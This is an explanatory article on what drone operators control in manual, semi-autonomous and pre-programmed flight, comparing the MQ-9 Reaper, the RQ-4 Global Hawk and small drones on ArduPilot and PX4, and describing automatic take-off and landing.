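# Flight modes in military drones: what operators control in manual, semi-autonomous and pre-programmed flight

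## What is a flight mode, and who crews a military drone?

A military drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Its crew works from the ground and shares the flying with an onboard computer. The flight mode determines which control tasks the aircraft performs itself and which commands it accepts from the operator. In manual flight, the pilot continuously controls the aircraft's attitude (how far it pitches and banks) and engine power, usually with a stick and throttle. In semi-autonomous flight, the operator sets goals such as a heading, an altitude or a waypoint (a point on the map), and the autopilot steers the aircraft to meet them. In pre-programmed flight, the aircraft follows a route and instructions loaded beforehand and needs no further commands.

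### Aircraft, station and crew

The autopilot is part of the aircraft's flight control system. Elmokadem (2021), in *Advanced Algorithms of Collision Free Navigation and Flocking for Autonomous UAVs*, describes this system as a small computer connected to the sensors most important for flight: motion sensors, an altimeter and, outdoors, a satellite-navigation receiver. (UAV, for unmanned aerial vehicle, is the usual technical term for a drone.) The system estimates the aircraft's height, speed and orientation and calculates commands for the engine and control surfaces. Drones with more demanding jobs also carry a more powerful mission computer for planning and image processing.

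The crew sits at a ground control station, the workstation from which it flies the aircraft and runs its sensors. In a late-1990s briefing hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the designers of an experimental American combat drone listed what such a station needs: a console, one or more displays, a keyboard and mouse, a stick and throttle, and at least two monitors for video from the aircraft or the airfield. In another slide hosted by the Federation, they compared a General Atomics station that had a stick with an E-Systems station that did not, and attributed the difference to two philosophies of control, one manual and one indirect.

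A radio link connects the aircraft to its ground station. The uplink sends commands to the aircraft, and the downlink returns its status and images. The textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* says the downlink also confirms that the aircraft has carried out a command. This feedback matters more than it would in a cockpit because a remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft turn or hear its engine change pitch. Range depends on the kind of link. The RQ-21A, a small reconnaissance drone, needs a clear line of sight between its radio and the station, and has a published limit of 50 nautical miles, according to Major David Zyga, a Marine Corps drone officer writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2020). Larger drones use satellites and can fly on a different continent from their crews.

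The crew at the controls is usually a pilot, who is responsible for the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who runs the camera and, on armed drones, usually the targeting laser. The crew of the MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's large strike and reconnaissance drone, uses this laser to mark targets for precise strikes, according to Bentley (2022), in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. A mission planner, who may never touch the controls, prepares the route and the instructions that the aircraft will follow. Planning is not always a separate job. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, assigns planning and replanning to a section or team leader. That leader works under a mission commander, who assesses the wider situation and manages contingencies.

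A long sortie may also pass between crews. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet calls this remote split operations. A launch and recovery crew at a forward airfield handles take-off and landing from its own ground control station, while a mission crew in the United States flies the rest by satellite. This lets the Air Force send fewer people abroad and keep control of many flights in one place. The split is now less strict. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who commanded Reaper units, told Task & Purpose that crews used to deploy around the world just to take off and land. He said an ordinary pilot and sensor operator can now do both by satellite from anywhere because the aircraft is much more automated.

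Military drones still require a high ratio of people to aircraft. *GURU* (2026) cites a 2019 statement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that each military drone needed at least one operator. Zyga writes that the Marine Corps uses one crew and one station for every RQ-21A in the air, and that such systems often need more personnel than many aircraft with pilots on board.

### Four layers of control

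Flying a drone involves several interdependent jobs. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) presents them as nested loops: an inner loop of guidance and motion control, a navigation loop around it, and an outer loop in which someone manages the mission and the payload. The inner loop is worth splitting in two, making four layers in total, because a computer can steady an aircraft while the pilot still steers it by hand.

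The lowest layer of control is keeping the aircraft stable, which means correcting for every gust before it causes a roll or a stall. The second is holding a heading and an altitude. The third is following a route, which means reaching the waypoints, on time if need be, and staying out of forbidden or defended airspace. The top layer is choosing the mission, which means deciding where to go, what to look at and what to do about it. Cummings and colleagues argue that this last layer calls for judgement and experience that automation generally could not supply when they wrote.

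The lower layers of control run faster, as *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) shows for a small civil drone with rotors. Its innermost controller, which governs how quickly the body rotates, has a bandwidth of about 40 radians per second, so it can respond to disturbances that repeat about six times a second. The attitude controller around it works at 5 to 10 radians per second. The next controller, for movement through the air, works at 1 to 2 radians per second, or roughly one cycle every three to six seconds, and route guidance sits outside that. A large fixed-wing aircraft will have different numbers, but the order is the same. Designers automate the lowest layers first because a person has time to pick a new waypoint but can't react fast enough to damp a wobble, especially over a radio link that adds a delay.

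If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. A plan for searching a valley, for example, is useless once the aircraft has stalled. Cummings and colleagues conclude from this that flying by hand takes up so much attention that the operator has little left for navigation and the mission. They link numerous crashes of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller forerunner, to operators who focused on the wrong loop. They also draw a dashed loop for monitoring the health of the aircraft's systems, a task that a busy operator attends to last.

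The three flight modes differ in which of these layers the human keeps.

| Layer | Manual flight | Semi-autonomous flight | Pre-programmed flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable | Pilot, often with computer help | Autopilot | Autopilot |
| Holding heading and altitude | Pilot | Autopilot, at values the operator sets | Autopilot, at values in the stored plan |
| Following a route | Pilot | Operator picks the next goal; autopilot flies to it | Autopilot, from the stored route |
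| Choosing the mission | People, during the flight | People, during the flight | People, before the flight |

In the bottom row, people do the work throughout, and only its timing changes. Zyga makes the same point about automation in general, using his coffee machine as an example. It starts brewing at the hour he programmed, so he still gave the command, only earlier. Similarly, a person may be asleep while a drone on a stored route carries out the commands they gave it.

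Real aircraft also do not fit neatly into the columns. A hold mode is an autopilot function that keeps one quantity, such as altitude or airspeed, at a set value. A pilot who switches on an airspeed hold while steering by hand has handed one part of the second layer to the autopilot and still controls the rest.

The three-way division dates back to at least 1997. The combat-drone briefing belonged to a programme called Future Aircraft Technology Enhancements, which Wright Laboratory, a US Air Force research laboratory, funded under a contract running from June to October that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation of American Scientists records the aircraft's three modes as Auto, Directed and Manual. Auto Flight resembled a cruise missile's flight. The crew loaded a program before launch and did not need to send any commands if everything went to plan, though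 they could transmit changes to the route. Directed Flight covered broad orders such as "hold", "land" or "return to base", as well as settings for heading, speed and altitude. Manual Flight meant control from outside the aircraft, for instance by stick and throttle. A directed command overrode the stored program, and a manual command overrode both.

In that scheme, either a pilot with a stick or a landing computer on the ground could control the aircraft in Manual Flight. Both sent the same radio commands and the aircraft treated them alike, so the label described the kind of command, not who had sent it. A further slide from the Federation of American Scientists shows that the designers also added protections to all three modes, which could overrule the pilot even in Manual. The aircraft automatically avoided the ground, would not descend below an altitude floor even on command, and ignored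 any instruction likely to cause a stall. The designers called these protections "override modes", although an override is usually an operator's command that replaces part of what the automation would otherwise do.

Other vocabularies cut the same ground differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recognises four modes of operation, which Elmokadem summarises. A remotely controlled drone has a pilot who flies without feedback from its sensors, typically by watching it. A teleoperated drone sends sensor data back, and the operator steers it directly or gives it intermediate goals, but it cannot avoid obstacles by itself. A semi-autonomous drone manages on its own between human interventions; in Elmokadem's example, it flies to listed waypoints and avoids obstacles on the way. A fully autonomous drone completes its mission without human interaction and adapts to changes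 as it goes. On that reading, an aircraft that flies blindly to each waypoint its operator sets is only teleoperated, though most people would call its flight semi-autonomous. A stored route flown blindly is not full autonomy either, since the aircraft adapts to nothing. (The legal term "semi-autonomous weapon" is different again, and concerns who selects the target.)

### A mode belongs to a task

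Strictly speaking, a mode applies to a single task rather than to the whole drone. An RQ-21A can fly a stored route while its operator turns the camera by hand, or the operator can steer the aircraft while the camera follows an object automatically. Militaries have long treated control of the payload and control of the aircraft as separable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Levels of UAV Access/Control* describes five levels. Users at the first two only receive the drone's data, either second-hand or directly. The third level adds control of the payload, the fourth control of the flight path, and the fifth control of launch and recovery. A user at the third level may therefore point the camera while someone else flies the aircraft.

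A single task can also offer several modes. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, use landing as their example. The operator may land the drone by hand, the drone may land itself while the operator keeps a veto (the power to disconnect the autopilot and take over), or it may land itself with no possibility of intervention. The two automatic modes look the same during a normal landing, but if something goes wrong, the operator can intervene only in the one with a veto.

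Saget and colleagues treat the power to select a flight mode as a second level of authority, above the authority that any mode confers. They note that the operator and the machine may select different modes. If the software can switch modes without the crew's request, a crew in full manual mode has less control than the mode suggests.

### Scales of automation

Engineers have often tried to reduce all this to a number. The best-known attempt comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, give its ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

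1. The human does everything.
2. The computer offers alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out that action if the human approves.
6. The computer allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if its own logic calls for it.
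10. The computer decides and acts, ignoring the human.

A hand-flown landing is at level 1, and an automatic landing that the human can veto is at about level 6. An automatic landing without a veto could be anywhere from level 7 to level 10. The human has no say beforehand at any of those four levels, which differ mostly in how much the human learns afterwards. So the scale measures control at the lower levels and mostly information from level 7 up.

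*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a partial solution by separating four functions that a machine might take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a different degree. A reconnaissance drone on a stored route acts almost entirely by itself and also collects its pictures by itself, but the analysis is manual if an analyst has to study every frame. Sheridan, who helped develop both schemes, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

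Zyga's ratings of the RQ-21A show that a single number can be a poor description of a drone's autonomy. Using a version of the ten-level scale, he puts flight along a pre-programmed route at level 7 and hand control of the camera at level 1. An aircraft doing both at once would average 4, which describes neither. The ratings also don't measure how much is at stake. Automatic camera tracking gets a 10, the top of the scale, although the operator orders it and it only keeps an object in the picture.

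Competing measures of autonomy also do not reliably show whether the skill comes from the vehicle or from a person. Atyabi and colleagues imagined three underwater vehicles making the same trip, one fully autonomous, one semi-autonomous and one under complete human control, and scored them on three published measures. All three vehicles scored the same on the measure from the Draper Laboratory, a US engineering laboratory, because it is based on what a vehicle can do, regardless of whether the ability lies in the vehicle or in a person controlling it over a good radio link. Another measure gave the three vehicles different scores, but those scores reflected only the best conditions. The researchers concluded that none of the measures truly captured the differences.

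The Defense Science Board went further and advised the Pentagon to drop "levels of autonomy" altogether. It objected that a system can be at several levels at once, and that the levels focus designers on the machine rather than on how people and the machine work together. It wanted designers to specify which functions the human performs and which the computer performs, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user. This takes more work than quoting a number, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge a drone's controls without it.

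The popular terms human "in the loop" (roughly level 5) and "on the loop" (level 6) have the same weakness. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that such phrases communicate little about actual control or oversight. For example, a veto is of little use to an operator who lacks the time or information to judge when to use it. Cummings and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles in the Iraq war, which fired unless an operator objected. The operators had about fifteen seconds to object, confusing and often incorrect displays, and too little training on a complex system. They did not object, and the missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

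## What does the operator control in each flight mode?

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to specify, for each function, what the human does and what the computer does. Each aircraft needs its own specification, because a word like "manual" refers to different controls on different drones. The Reaper, the Global Hawk (a large, unarmed American reconnaissance drone) and the small drones that run on free autopilot software each divide the work quite differently.

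Drone terminology once partly reflected what the operator controlled. In *Crash Course*, a NASA book about drone accidents, Merlin (2013) explains that people called an aircraft "remotely piloted" if an operator flew it with stick-and-rudder controls in a ground cockpit, and "autonomous" if an onboard computer flew it and took only navigation input from the ground. In 2010 the US Air Force began calling both kinds "remotely piloted aircraft" to emphasize that people take part either way. The shared name is accurate in that respect, but it doesn't show how much their roles differ.

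### MQ-9 Reaper: stick, throttle and separate holds

With the autopilot off, a Reaper pilot flies with a stick and throttle, much as in a cockpit.

Flying by hand from the ground is hard work. In October 1973 NASA dropped an unpowered, three-eighths-scale model of the F-15 fighter from the wing of a B-52 bomber, and the test pilot Einar Enevoldson flew it from a ground station for nine minutes. His heart rate reached 130 to 140 beats a minute, according to Merlin, against 70 to 80 on a typical test flight with the pilot aboard. Time also seemed to go faster, which Enevoldson blamed on the missing sensations of flight. When he repeated the mission in a simulator, it had to run at one and a half times real speed for the pace to feel the same.

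A satellite link makes this worse by adding a delay, so most Reaper mission crews fly mainly through the autopilot. This comes from interviews for the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper that crashed in Nevada in December 2012. Over the satellite, the aircraft could seem to take "a couple of seconds" to respond to the stick. Pilots might still use the stick to bank into a turn, but most changed height by entering a new altitude and a rate of climb or descent. The investigators noted that they had little practice in using the stick for pitch and bank at once. Take-offs and landings use a direct radio link because of the delay.

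The pilot can switch on either the autopilot's altitude hold or its airspeed hold without the other. Besides maintaining altitude or airspeed, each hold changes what the pilot's controls do.

The airspeed hold controls speed by changing the aircraft's pitch. If the speed falls below the set value, the autopilot lowers the nose so that the aircraft speeds up. The pilot can pull against this with the stick. While the altitude hold is on, the autopilot sets the engine power, and the flight control software is designed to ignore the pilot's throttle lever.

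When only the airspeed hold is on, the throttle works again, but pulling it back makes the aircraft descend rather than slow down as a pilot would normally expect. This happens because the autopilot lowers the nose to maintain airspeed. To a pilot who has forgotten the hold is on, the nose appears to drop for no reason.

This is how "manual" flight can still have an autopilot in it. On the Nevada flight, the pilot switched off the altitude hold at 26,000 feet and "began a manual descent", in the investigators' words, with the nose six degrees down and the wings banked about 20 degrees left. The airspeed hold was still on. He was flying by hand, and the autopilot was still able to move the nose. (A wrongly adjusted throttle turned this ordinary mixture into an accident.)

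The two holds also return control to the pilot differently. When the pilot on that flight switched off the airspeed hold, the aircraft kept the nose angle the autopilot had left, 15 degrees down. When he switched off the altitude hold, the engine went at once to the power set by the throttle lever, which had had no effect a moment earlier. So a pilot needs to check the lever before switching off the altitude hold, and the nose angle when switching off the airspeed hold.

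Even with both holds off, the Reaper's stall protection still pushes the nose down to regain speed if the aircraft flies too slowly. The pilot has full control only after using a command called "landing configuration", which turns off this protection along with the holds. In another accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, a crew took over a Reaper at 8,500 feet without noticing that someone had preset a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. When they engaged the setting, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot mistook the climb for a malfunction and stopped it with "landing configuration", which also switched off the stall protection. The 1997 combat drone, by contrast, was designed to keep its protections running in every mode.

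A Reaper pilot who reports flying "manually" could have one hold on, no holds but stall protection on, or no automatic help with speed, height or stalls.

Stored routes play a smaller part in this family of aircraft, because the crew steers on an ordinary sortie. The clearest published example of a stored route is a fallback. When a Predator's flight computer began to fail over the Middle East, the aircraft automatically loaded an "emergency mission", a stored set of waypoints and altitudes, according to the U.S. Air Force. It began to fly that route when the command link failed. The Reaper has also gained an automatic take-off and landing system, which a crew must still supervise, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

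### RQ-4 Global Hawk: a stored plan and six commands

Unlike a Reaper, which its pilot steers, a Global Hawk follows its stored plan until the pilot intervenes. The pilot's workstation consists of a keyboard, a mouse and two monitors, with no stick, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), the manual now in force for US crews. One pilot can fly the aircraft, and a sensor operator has to be present only when someone must run the sensors or the pilot asks for one.

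Most of the decisions therefore come before take-off. Planners at the home base write the mission and maintenance staff load it into the aircraft's computers, according to AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East. Unit leaders must approve each plan, and every crew must check that it is using an approved version. The plan covers the route, the approaches and go-arounds, and the emergency airfields. It can also include "termination points", uninhabited places where the aircraft can be crashed deliberately if it can't land safely.

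Crews rely on the flight plan when they change pilots mid-flight. Under Air Combat Command's rules, the outgoing pilot normally waits to hand over until the aircraft can fly without intervention throughout the briefing and handover.

*Global Hawk Operational Overview*, a set of slides by Molinari, a Global Hawk pilot at Edwards Air Force Base, contains the fullest public list of commands a pilot can use to depart from the stored mission. It lists six. The slides are undated, but a code on them ending in "01" suggests 2001.

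| Command | What the pilot changes | What continues automatically | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-track control | Altitude and airspeed | Steering along the stored route | No choice of climb or descent rate; speed at most 10 knots below the schedule |
| Override control | Heading, altitude, rate of climb or descent, airspeed | Stabilising the aircraft and flying it to the new values | At most 1,600 feet per minute up or down; same speed limit |
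| Suspend | Interrupts the route | A preset oval holding orbit, with straight legs of 1 minute below 14,000 feet and 1.5 minutes above | No guarantee of terrain avoidance |
| Go to | The next waypoint | The flight to that waypoint, then the rest of the stored plan | Available only from on-track control, override or suspend; no guarantee of terrain avoidance until the aircraft passes the waypoint |
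| Return to base | Ends the mission | A stored route home | The route is the one in the plan |
| Land | Orders a landing | The flight to the start of the approach, then the stored approach | No guarantee of terrain avoidance; can cancel the automatic go-around |

None of the six modes gives the pilot control of pitch, bank or engine power. Even in override, the most hands-on mode, the pilot only sets target values. The computer always controls the lowest of the four layers, and the pilot can take over the second and third.

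The planning process helps explain the warnings about terrain. Air Combat Command requires planners to ensure that their plans clear all obstacles. A pilot who sends the aircraft directly to a waypoint, or puts it in a holding orbit at its current position, takes it off the route the planners checked. The protection probably came from the route itself, and the aircraft has no equivalent under these three commands, so the pilot has to spot high ground using a map and a mouse.

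"Land" is the most awkward command because its effect depends on where the aircraft is. An approach begins at a point in the plan called the initial approach fix, and the final descent begins at a second point, the final approach fix. If the aircraft has not reached the initial fix when the pilot orders a landing, it flies straight there and then follows the stored approach. If it has already passed the initial fix, the command becomes "must land". This removes the approach's main safeguard, the automatic go-around that the aircraft might otherwise make on the final descent.

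Pilots have good reasons to want that power. In *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, Cantwell (2021) describes flying the RQ-4D Phoenix, a Global Hawk derivative, as commander of the NATO force that operates it from Sicily. The aircraft automatically breaks off a landing and climbs away (a go-around) if it detects a doubtful navigation solution, a poor approach angle or unbalanced fuel. But if it meets ice on the way down, a go-around would send it back up into the ice and perhaps leave it holding there, so the pilot blocks the automatic go-around. The pilot, who never touches the flight controls, can also order a go-around at any time if the aircraft looks unsafe to land.

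A Global Hawk pilot cannot recover the aircraft from an unusual attitude, meaning a dangerously steep pitch or bank. Molinari explains that the designers expected the automation to avoid such attitudes and so provided no means of recovering from one. The pilot can only wait to see whether the aircraft rights itself, or end the flight. In June 2017, faulty navigation equipment put a Global Hawk into an unusual attitude over California, and it broke up in the air, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released*. A Reaper pilot can try to recover using the stick, though with a two-second delay this may not help much.

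Molinari's account still holds overall. Cantwell was still flying by "mouse clicks and waypoints" in 2021, and the 2026 manual is still written for approved plans, a keyboard and a mouse. In the manual, pilots send the aircraft limits as well as destinations. Pilots with clearance to fly between 51,000 and 53,000 feet level off at 52,000 and send a maximum altitude of 53,000, which they must update whenever the clearance changes. The ground equipment is newer. Northrop Grumman's *RQ-4 Global Hawk Modernized Ground Segment Comes in From the Cold* describes integrated screens and automated mission planning, which the company was flight-testing around 2021. The exact speed and climb limits are less certain, since only the early slides give them.

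Override may also work differently, or at least more narrowly, than in Molinari's slides, which present it as a transfer of control away from autonomous flight. In 2021, a crew at Grand Forks, North Dakota, overrode only the altitude, and the aircraft kept flying its stored go-around route 4,000 feet too high, according to *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Molinari's on-track control would work the same way. This also fits the usual sense of an override, so a pilot has to know which parts of the automation are still running.

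According to Cantwell, the RQ-4D manages its own speed, turns, climbs and descents with little help. It has no automated awareness of borders, threats, fuel or failing systems, so the pilot handles those. He thinks engineers could automate more of this work, such as keeping the aircraft inside a border. But each new set of sensors or data connections costs millions of dollars to build and certify as airworthy, and a human is often cheaper. If he is right, the division of labour on this aircraft depends partly on cost, as well as on any principle about what people should decide.

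Those remaining decisions can be major. When a Global Hawk's engine stopped off Spain in June 2018, the automation could keep the aircraft gliding, but the pilot had to decide where to take it. He tried to divert to the naval station at Rota and glided for almost an hour, then judged that the aircraft could not reach the airfield and chose to ditch it in the sea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

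### Small drones on open-source autopilots

Small drones usually let one operator move between far more modes, often with a switch on a handheld transmitter. Many of these drones run ArduPilot or PX4, two free, open-source programs whose code anyone may copy and change. Both began as civilian software, but armies use them too. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's founders, recognised the software in footage of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025.

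Military products offer similar functions under other names. Defense Update, a trade publication, describes small drones with a "move to point" function, a "camera guide" that steers the aircraft to keep a target in view, and a "convoy mode" in which the drone follows its operator's vehicle and monitors the road ahead. These functions let an ordinary soldier use the drone without learning to fly it.

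ArduPilot has 25 built-in modes for helicopters and multirotors (drones with several rotors), and about ten of them are in regular use, according to ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*. The modes differ in whether the pilot or the autopilot controls height and position, and in what the drone must be able to sense.

Stabilised flight needs the least sensor data. In ArduPilot's Stabilize mode, the operator tilts the drone with the stick and sets its height with the throttle, and the autopilot levels the drone when the stick returns to the centre. This mode doesn't need satellite positioning, because the autopilot only has to measure which way is up. The drone drifts with the wind unless the operator corrects it. A related mode, Alt Hold, also keeps the height steady, which requires an altitude sensor.

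In a position-hold mode, such as ArduPilot's Loiter, the drone holds its position against the wind when the operator lets go of the sticks. The sticks control its movement over the ground instead of its tilt. This mode requires a position measurement, typically from satellites, and needs a compass to work well. PX4's *Flight Modes* lists other ways to measure position, including optical flow, which uses a camera to track the drone's movement relative to the ground.

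In guided mode, the operator sets an altitude and picks a point on a map instead of steering with the sticks, and the drone flies there. A multirotor then hovers until the operator picks another point, while a fixed-wing drone circles because it can't stop in the air. Guided mode requires a position fix, a telemetry radio (which carries data between the drone and the ground), and a computer or tablet running a program such as Mission Planner, according to ArduPilot's *Guided Mode*.

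In mission mode, which ArduPilot calls Auto, the drone follows a stored list of instructions. It also needs a position fix, but a fixed-wing drone does not need the handheld transmitter, according to the aeroplane edition of ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*. Return mode brings the drone back above its take-off point and may land it. A variant retraces the outward path, which is useful if a hill or building blocks the direct line home.

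ArduPilot will not switch into a mode that needs a position unless it has a valid one. If an enemy jams the satellite signals and the drone has no other way of locating itself, guided, mission and return modes all become unavailable at once. The operator is left with the modes that demand the most skill, and a soldier trained only to tap points on a map would have trouble using them. A few modes are partial exceptions, including Circle, a fixed-wing mode that needs no satellite fix and keeps the aircraft in a gentle turn.

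In ArduPilot, "manual" can mean direct control of a fixed-wing drone or assisted control of a multirotor. On a fixed-wing drone, Manual mode passes the operator's stick movements straight to the control surfaces. On a multirotor, typing the command for manual mode puts the drone into Stabilize, according to ArduPilot's guide to its command-line software.

To stop an automatic manoeuvre, the operator generally has to change the mode. In PX4's automatic modes, the sticks by default only change the mode, so the operator cannot nudge the drone off course and let it carry on. When testing precision landing, in which a drone homes in on a beacon, operators should be ready for sudden movements and retake control by switching to Stabilize, Alt Hold or Loiter, according to ArduPilot's *Precision Landing and Loiter*. ArduPilot also has a Brake mode that halts a multirotor immediately, but it too needs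 a position fix. On fixed-wing aircraft, operators can set up ArduPilot so that the throttle stick adjusts the speed during an automatic flight without ending it.

Besides the operator, a command in the stored mission can change the mode, and so can a companion computer, a second onboard computer that runs more demanding software. Saget and colleagues described the power to change modes as the second level of authority, and these drones are designed to spread it across several holders.

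### Moving to a new orbit 10 kilometres away

Suppose a small fixed-wing drone is circling a village, and its crew wants it to circle a bridge 10 km away instead. The drone runs ArduPilot, which offers all three kinds of flight. At its cruising speed of 20 metres per second, the trip takes a little over eight minutes in any mode.

In manual flight, the operator steers the drone the whole way, with no automatic control of its path. They bank the drone out of its circle, level the wings when it points at the bridge, and then keep correcting its heading, height and speed for eight minutes. At the bridge they bank again and hold the turn, tightening or widening it to correct for the wind. To stop the move, they steer somewhere else. The drawback is that an operator who looks away to study the bridge stops controlling the drone.

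In semi-autonomous flight, the operator chooses guided mode, sets an altitude and picks the bridge on the map. The autopilot then sets the bank angle and throttle, corrects for wind, and circles the drone when it arrives. This leaves the operator eight minutes to watch the video. They can stop the move by picking another point, ordering the drone to circle where it is, or switching to a mode that lets them fly with the sticks. They are still responsible for the choice of point. If a ridge lies between the village and the bridge and the altitude they set is too low, an autopilot that follows only a map point and an altitude will fly the drone into the ridge.

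In pre-programmed flight, someone decides before take-off where the drone will go and when. The stored mission might tell it to circle a village for half an hour and then fly to a bridge, which it does without any command from the operator. This is convenient if the plan was right. If something interesting happens in the village just before the half hour is up, the operator has to notice in time and take the drone out of mission mode to keep it there. If the bridge was not in the plan, someone must send the drone a revised mission or use guided mode to direct it there.

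On the Reaper, the same job would combine manual and automatic control. With the altitude and airspeed holds on, the pilot could use the stick to bank toward the bridge, fly there, and bank again to circle, while the autopilot maintained height and speed. The pilot could abandon the move by turning away, but would have to switch off the altitude hold before taking back the throttle.

A Global Hawk would cover the 10 km in under a minute, and its new orbit would overlap the old one. The RQ-4D flies at about 350 knots and often needs a turn radius of more than 5 miles, according to Cantwell. Using Molinari's commands, the pilot could override the heading, wait, and then suspend the mission near the bridge. The aircraft would choose its own bank angle and fly its preset oval, which the pilot can't reshape. At that speed, each straight leg would be about 16 km long. The pilot could end the orbit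 with "go to" or "return to base", but any new command has to travel over the command link, and the aircraft then needs a turn several miles wide to change course.

All these ways of stopping the aircraft require a working uplink, except for whatever the drone's own software does without one.

### The powers that each mode leaves to the operator

The table marks a power as retained if the operator can use it without leaving the mode. The "abort" column shows how the operator can leave the mode, and the last column shows how the flight can end. The Global Hawk rows are based on the commands Molinari describes and Cantwell's account of landing.

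| Mode | Attitude | Speed | Route | Abort | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, no holds | Yes, with stall protection unless switched off | Yes, with nose and throttle | Yes | Steer elsewhere | By hand, or automatic on newer systems |
| Reaper, airspeed hold only | Bank; can pull against the autopilot in pitch | Sets the value | Yes | Steer elsewhere or switch off the hold | By hand after switching off the hold, or automatic |
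| Reaper, altitude and airspeed holds | Bank | Sets the value; throttle lever has no effect | Yes | Steer elsewhere or switch off the holds | By hand after switching off the holds, or automatic |
| Global Hawk, stored plan | No | No | No | Any of the six commands except "go to" | Automatic; pilot can order or block a go-around |
| Global Hawk, on-track control | No | Down to 10 knots below schedule | Altitude only | Another command | Automatic, as above |
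| Global Hawk, override | No | Down to 10 knots below schedule | Heading and altitude | Another command | Automatic, as above |
| Multirotor, stabilised | Tilt, with self-levelling | Yes | Yes | Centre the stick; drone may drift | By hand |
| Multirotor, position hold | No; sticks command movement | Yes | Yes | Release the sticks; drone stays put | By hand |
| Small drone, guided | No | Optional adjustment on fixed-wing drones | Picks each point | New point or new mode | After a change of mode |
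| Small drone, mission | No | Optional adjustment on fixed-wing drones | Set before flight | New mode | Automatic if the mission includes it |
| Small drone, return | No | Optional adjustment on fixed-wing drones | No | New mode | Automatic on some settings; otherwise after a change of mode |

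## How do drones take off and land automatically?

A drone that takes off and lands automatically follows a stored pattern around the airfield. Its onboard computer measures height, position and speed and operates the engine and control surfaces, while the crew starts the process and monitors it. Pilots of some aircraft, such as the Global Hawk, have no other way to land. The Reaper gained the ability much later, and it is useful on that aircraft mainly because crews control it over a satellite link.

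### Landing through a two-second delay

Over a satellite link, a Reaper can seem to take about two seconds to respond to the stick. In that time, an aircraft travels roughly one metre for every knot of its speed.

The Watchkeeper, a British Army reconnaissance drone with an 11-metre wingspan, slows to about 55 knots for landing, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016). With a two-second delay, it would travel 57 metres and descend 3 metres on its usual 3-degree approach before its pilot saw the effect of a command. The Watchkeeper uses a direct radio link, so these figures only show the scale of the problem. A Reaper is much heavier and lands faster. At an illustrative speed of 100 knots, it would travel 103 metres and descend more than 5 metres at the same angle during the delay.

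The Watchkeeper begins to flatten its descent 7 metres above the runway, about nine seconds before it touches down. In that time, a pilot with a two-second control delay would see the results of about four corrections. A pilot who sees no immediate response may also push the stick further, and the aircraft then responds to both movements.

Manual landings rely on a direct radio link to avoid the delay of a satellite link. An autopilot doesn't have this problem because it takes measurements and makes corrections on board the aircraft. The crew only needs to send occasional orders by satellite, such as to land or to break off a landing, and a two-second delay is acceptable if they send these early enough.

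### The Reaper's automatic system

The US Air Force calls the Reaper's system the Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability. According to Rosado (2021), in *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, it consists mostly of new software, which lets the pilot activate and then monitor a pre-planned flight profile. The plan has to suit the airfield. Creech Air Force Base in Nevada has mountains around it, so a project officer there worked with the manufacturer, General Atomics, on a flight pattern that would avoid them.

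The system also needs the runway's exact location. Under the original procedure, a crew had to taxi a Reaper down the runway and electronically mark each reference point when the aircraft was on it. A Reaper could therefore land automatically only at an airfield that another Reaper had already visited, which ruled out unplanned diversions to new airfields.

The Air Force removed that restriction in stages. One of its offices first tested the system in October 2020. Operational test pilots from the 556th Test and Evaluation Squadron first used it on 26 February 2021, at Creech. The squadron's lead test pilot told Rosado that practice with satellite crews would come later.

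Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* describes two days of flights that July by a crew at Nellis Air Force Base, 55.6 miles from the aircraft's starting point at Creech. On the first day, the Reaper taxied, took off and flew to Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, where it landed, taxied and took off again before returning to Creech. The crew controlled the whole trip by satellite. They used imagery in their ground cockpit to produce the reference points for the automatic landing.

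On the second day the aircraft flew to Holloman Air Force Base, also in New Mexico, and the crew surveyed the runway with the camera in the Reaper's targeting pod. They fed the results into the landing system, which used them to fly a circuit of the airfield, land and take off again. The squadron concluded that a Reaper could now divert to a foreign airfield where no Reaper had ever been. The tests support this only indirectly, because Cannon and Holloman both already had Reaper units and helped with the flights. But the camera survey should work just as well at an unfamiliar runway if the crew can see it clearly.

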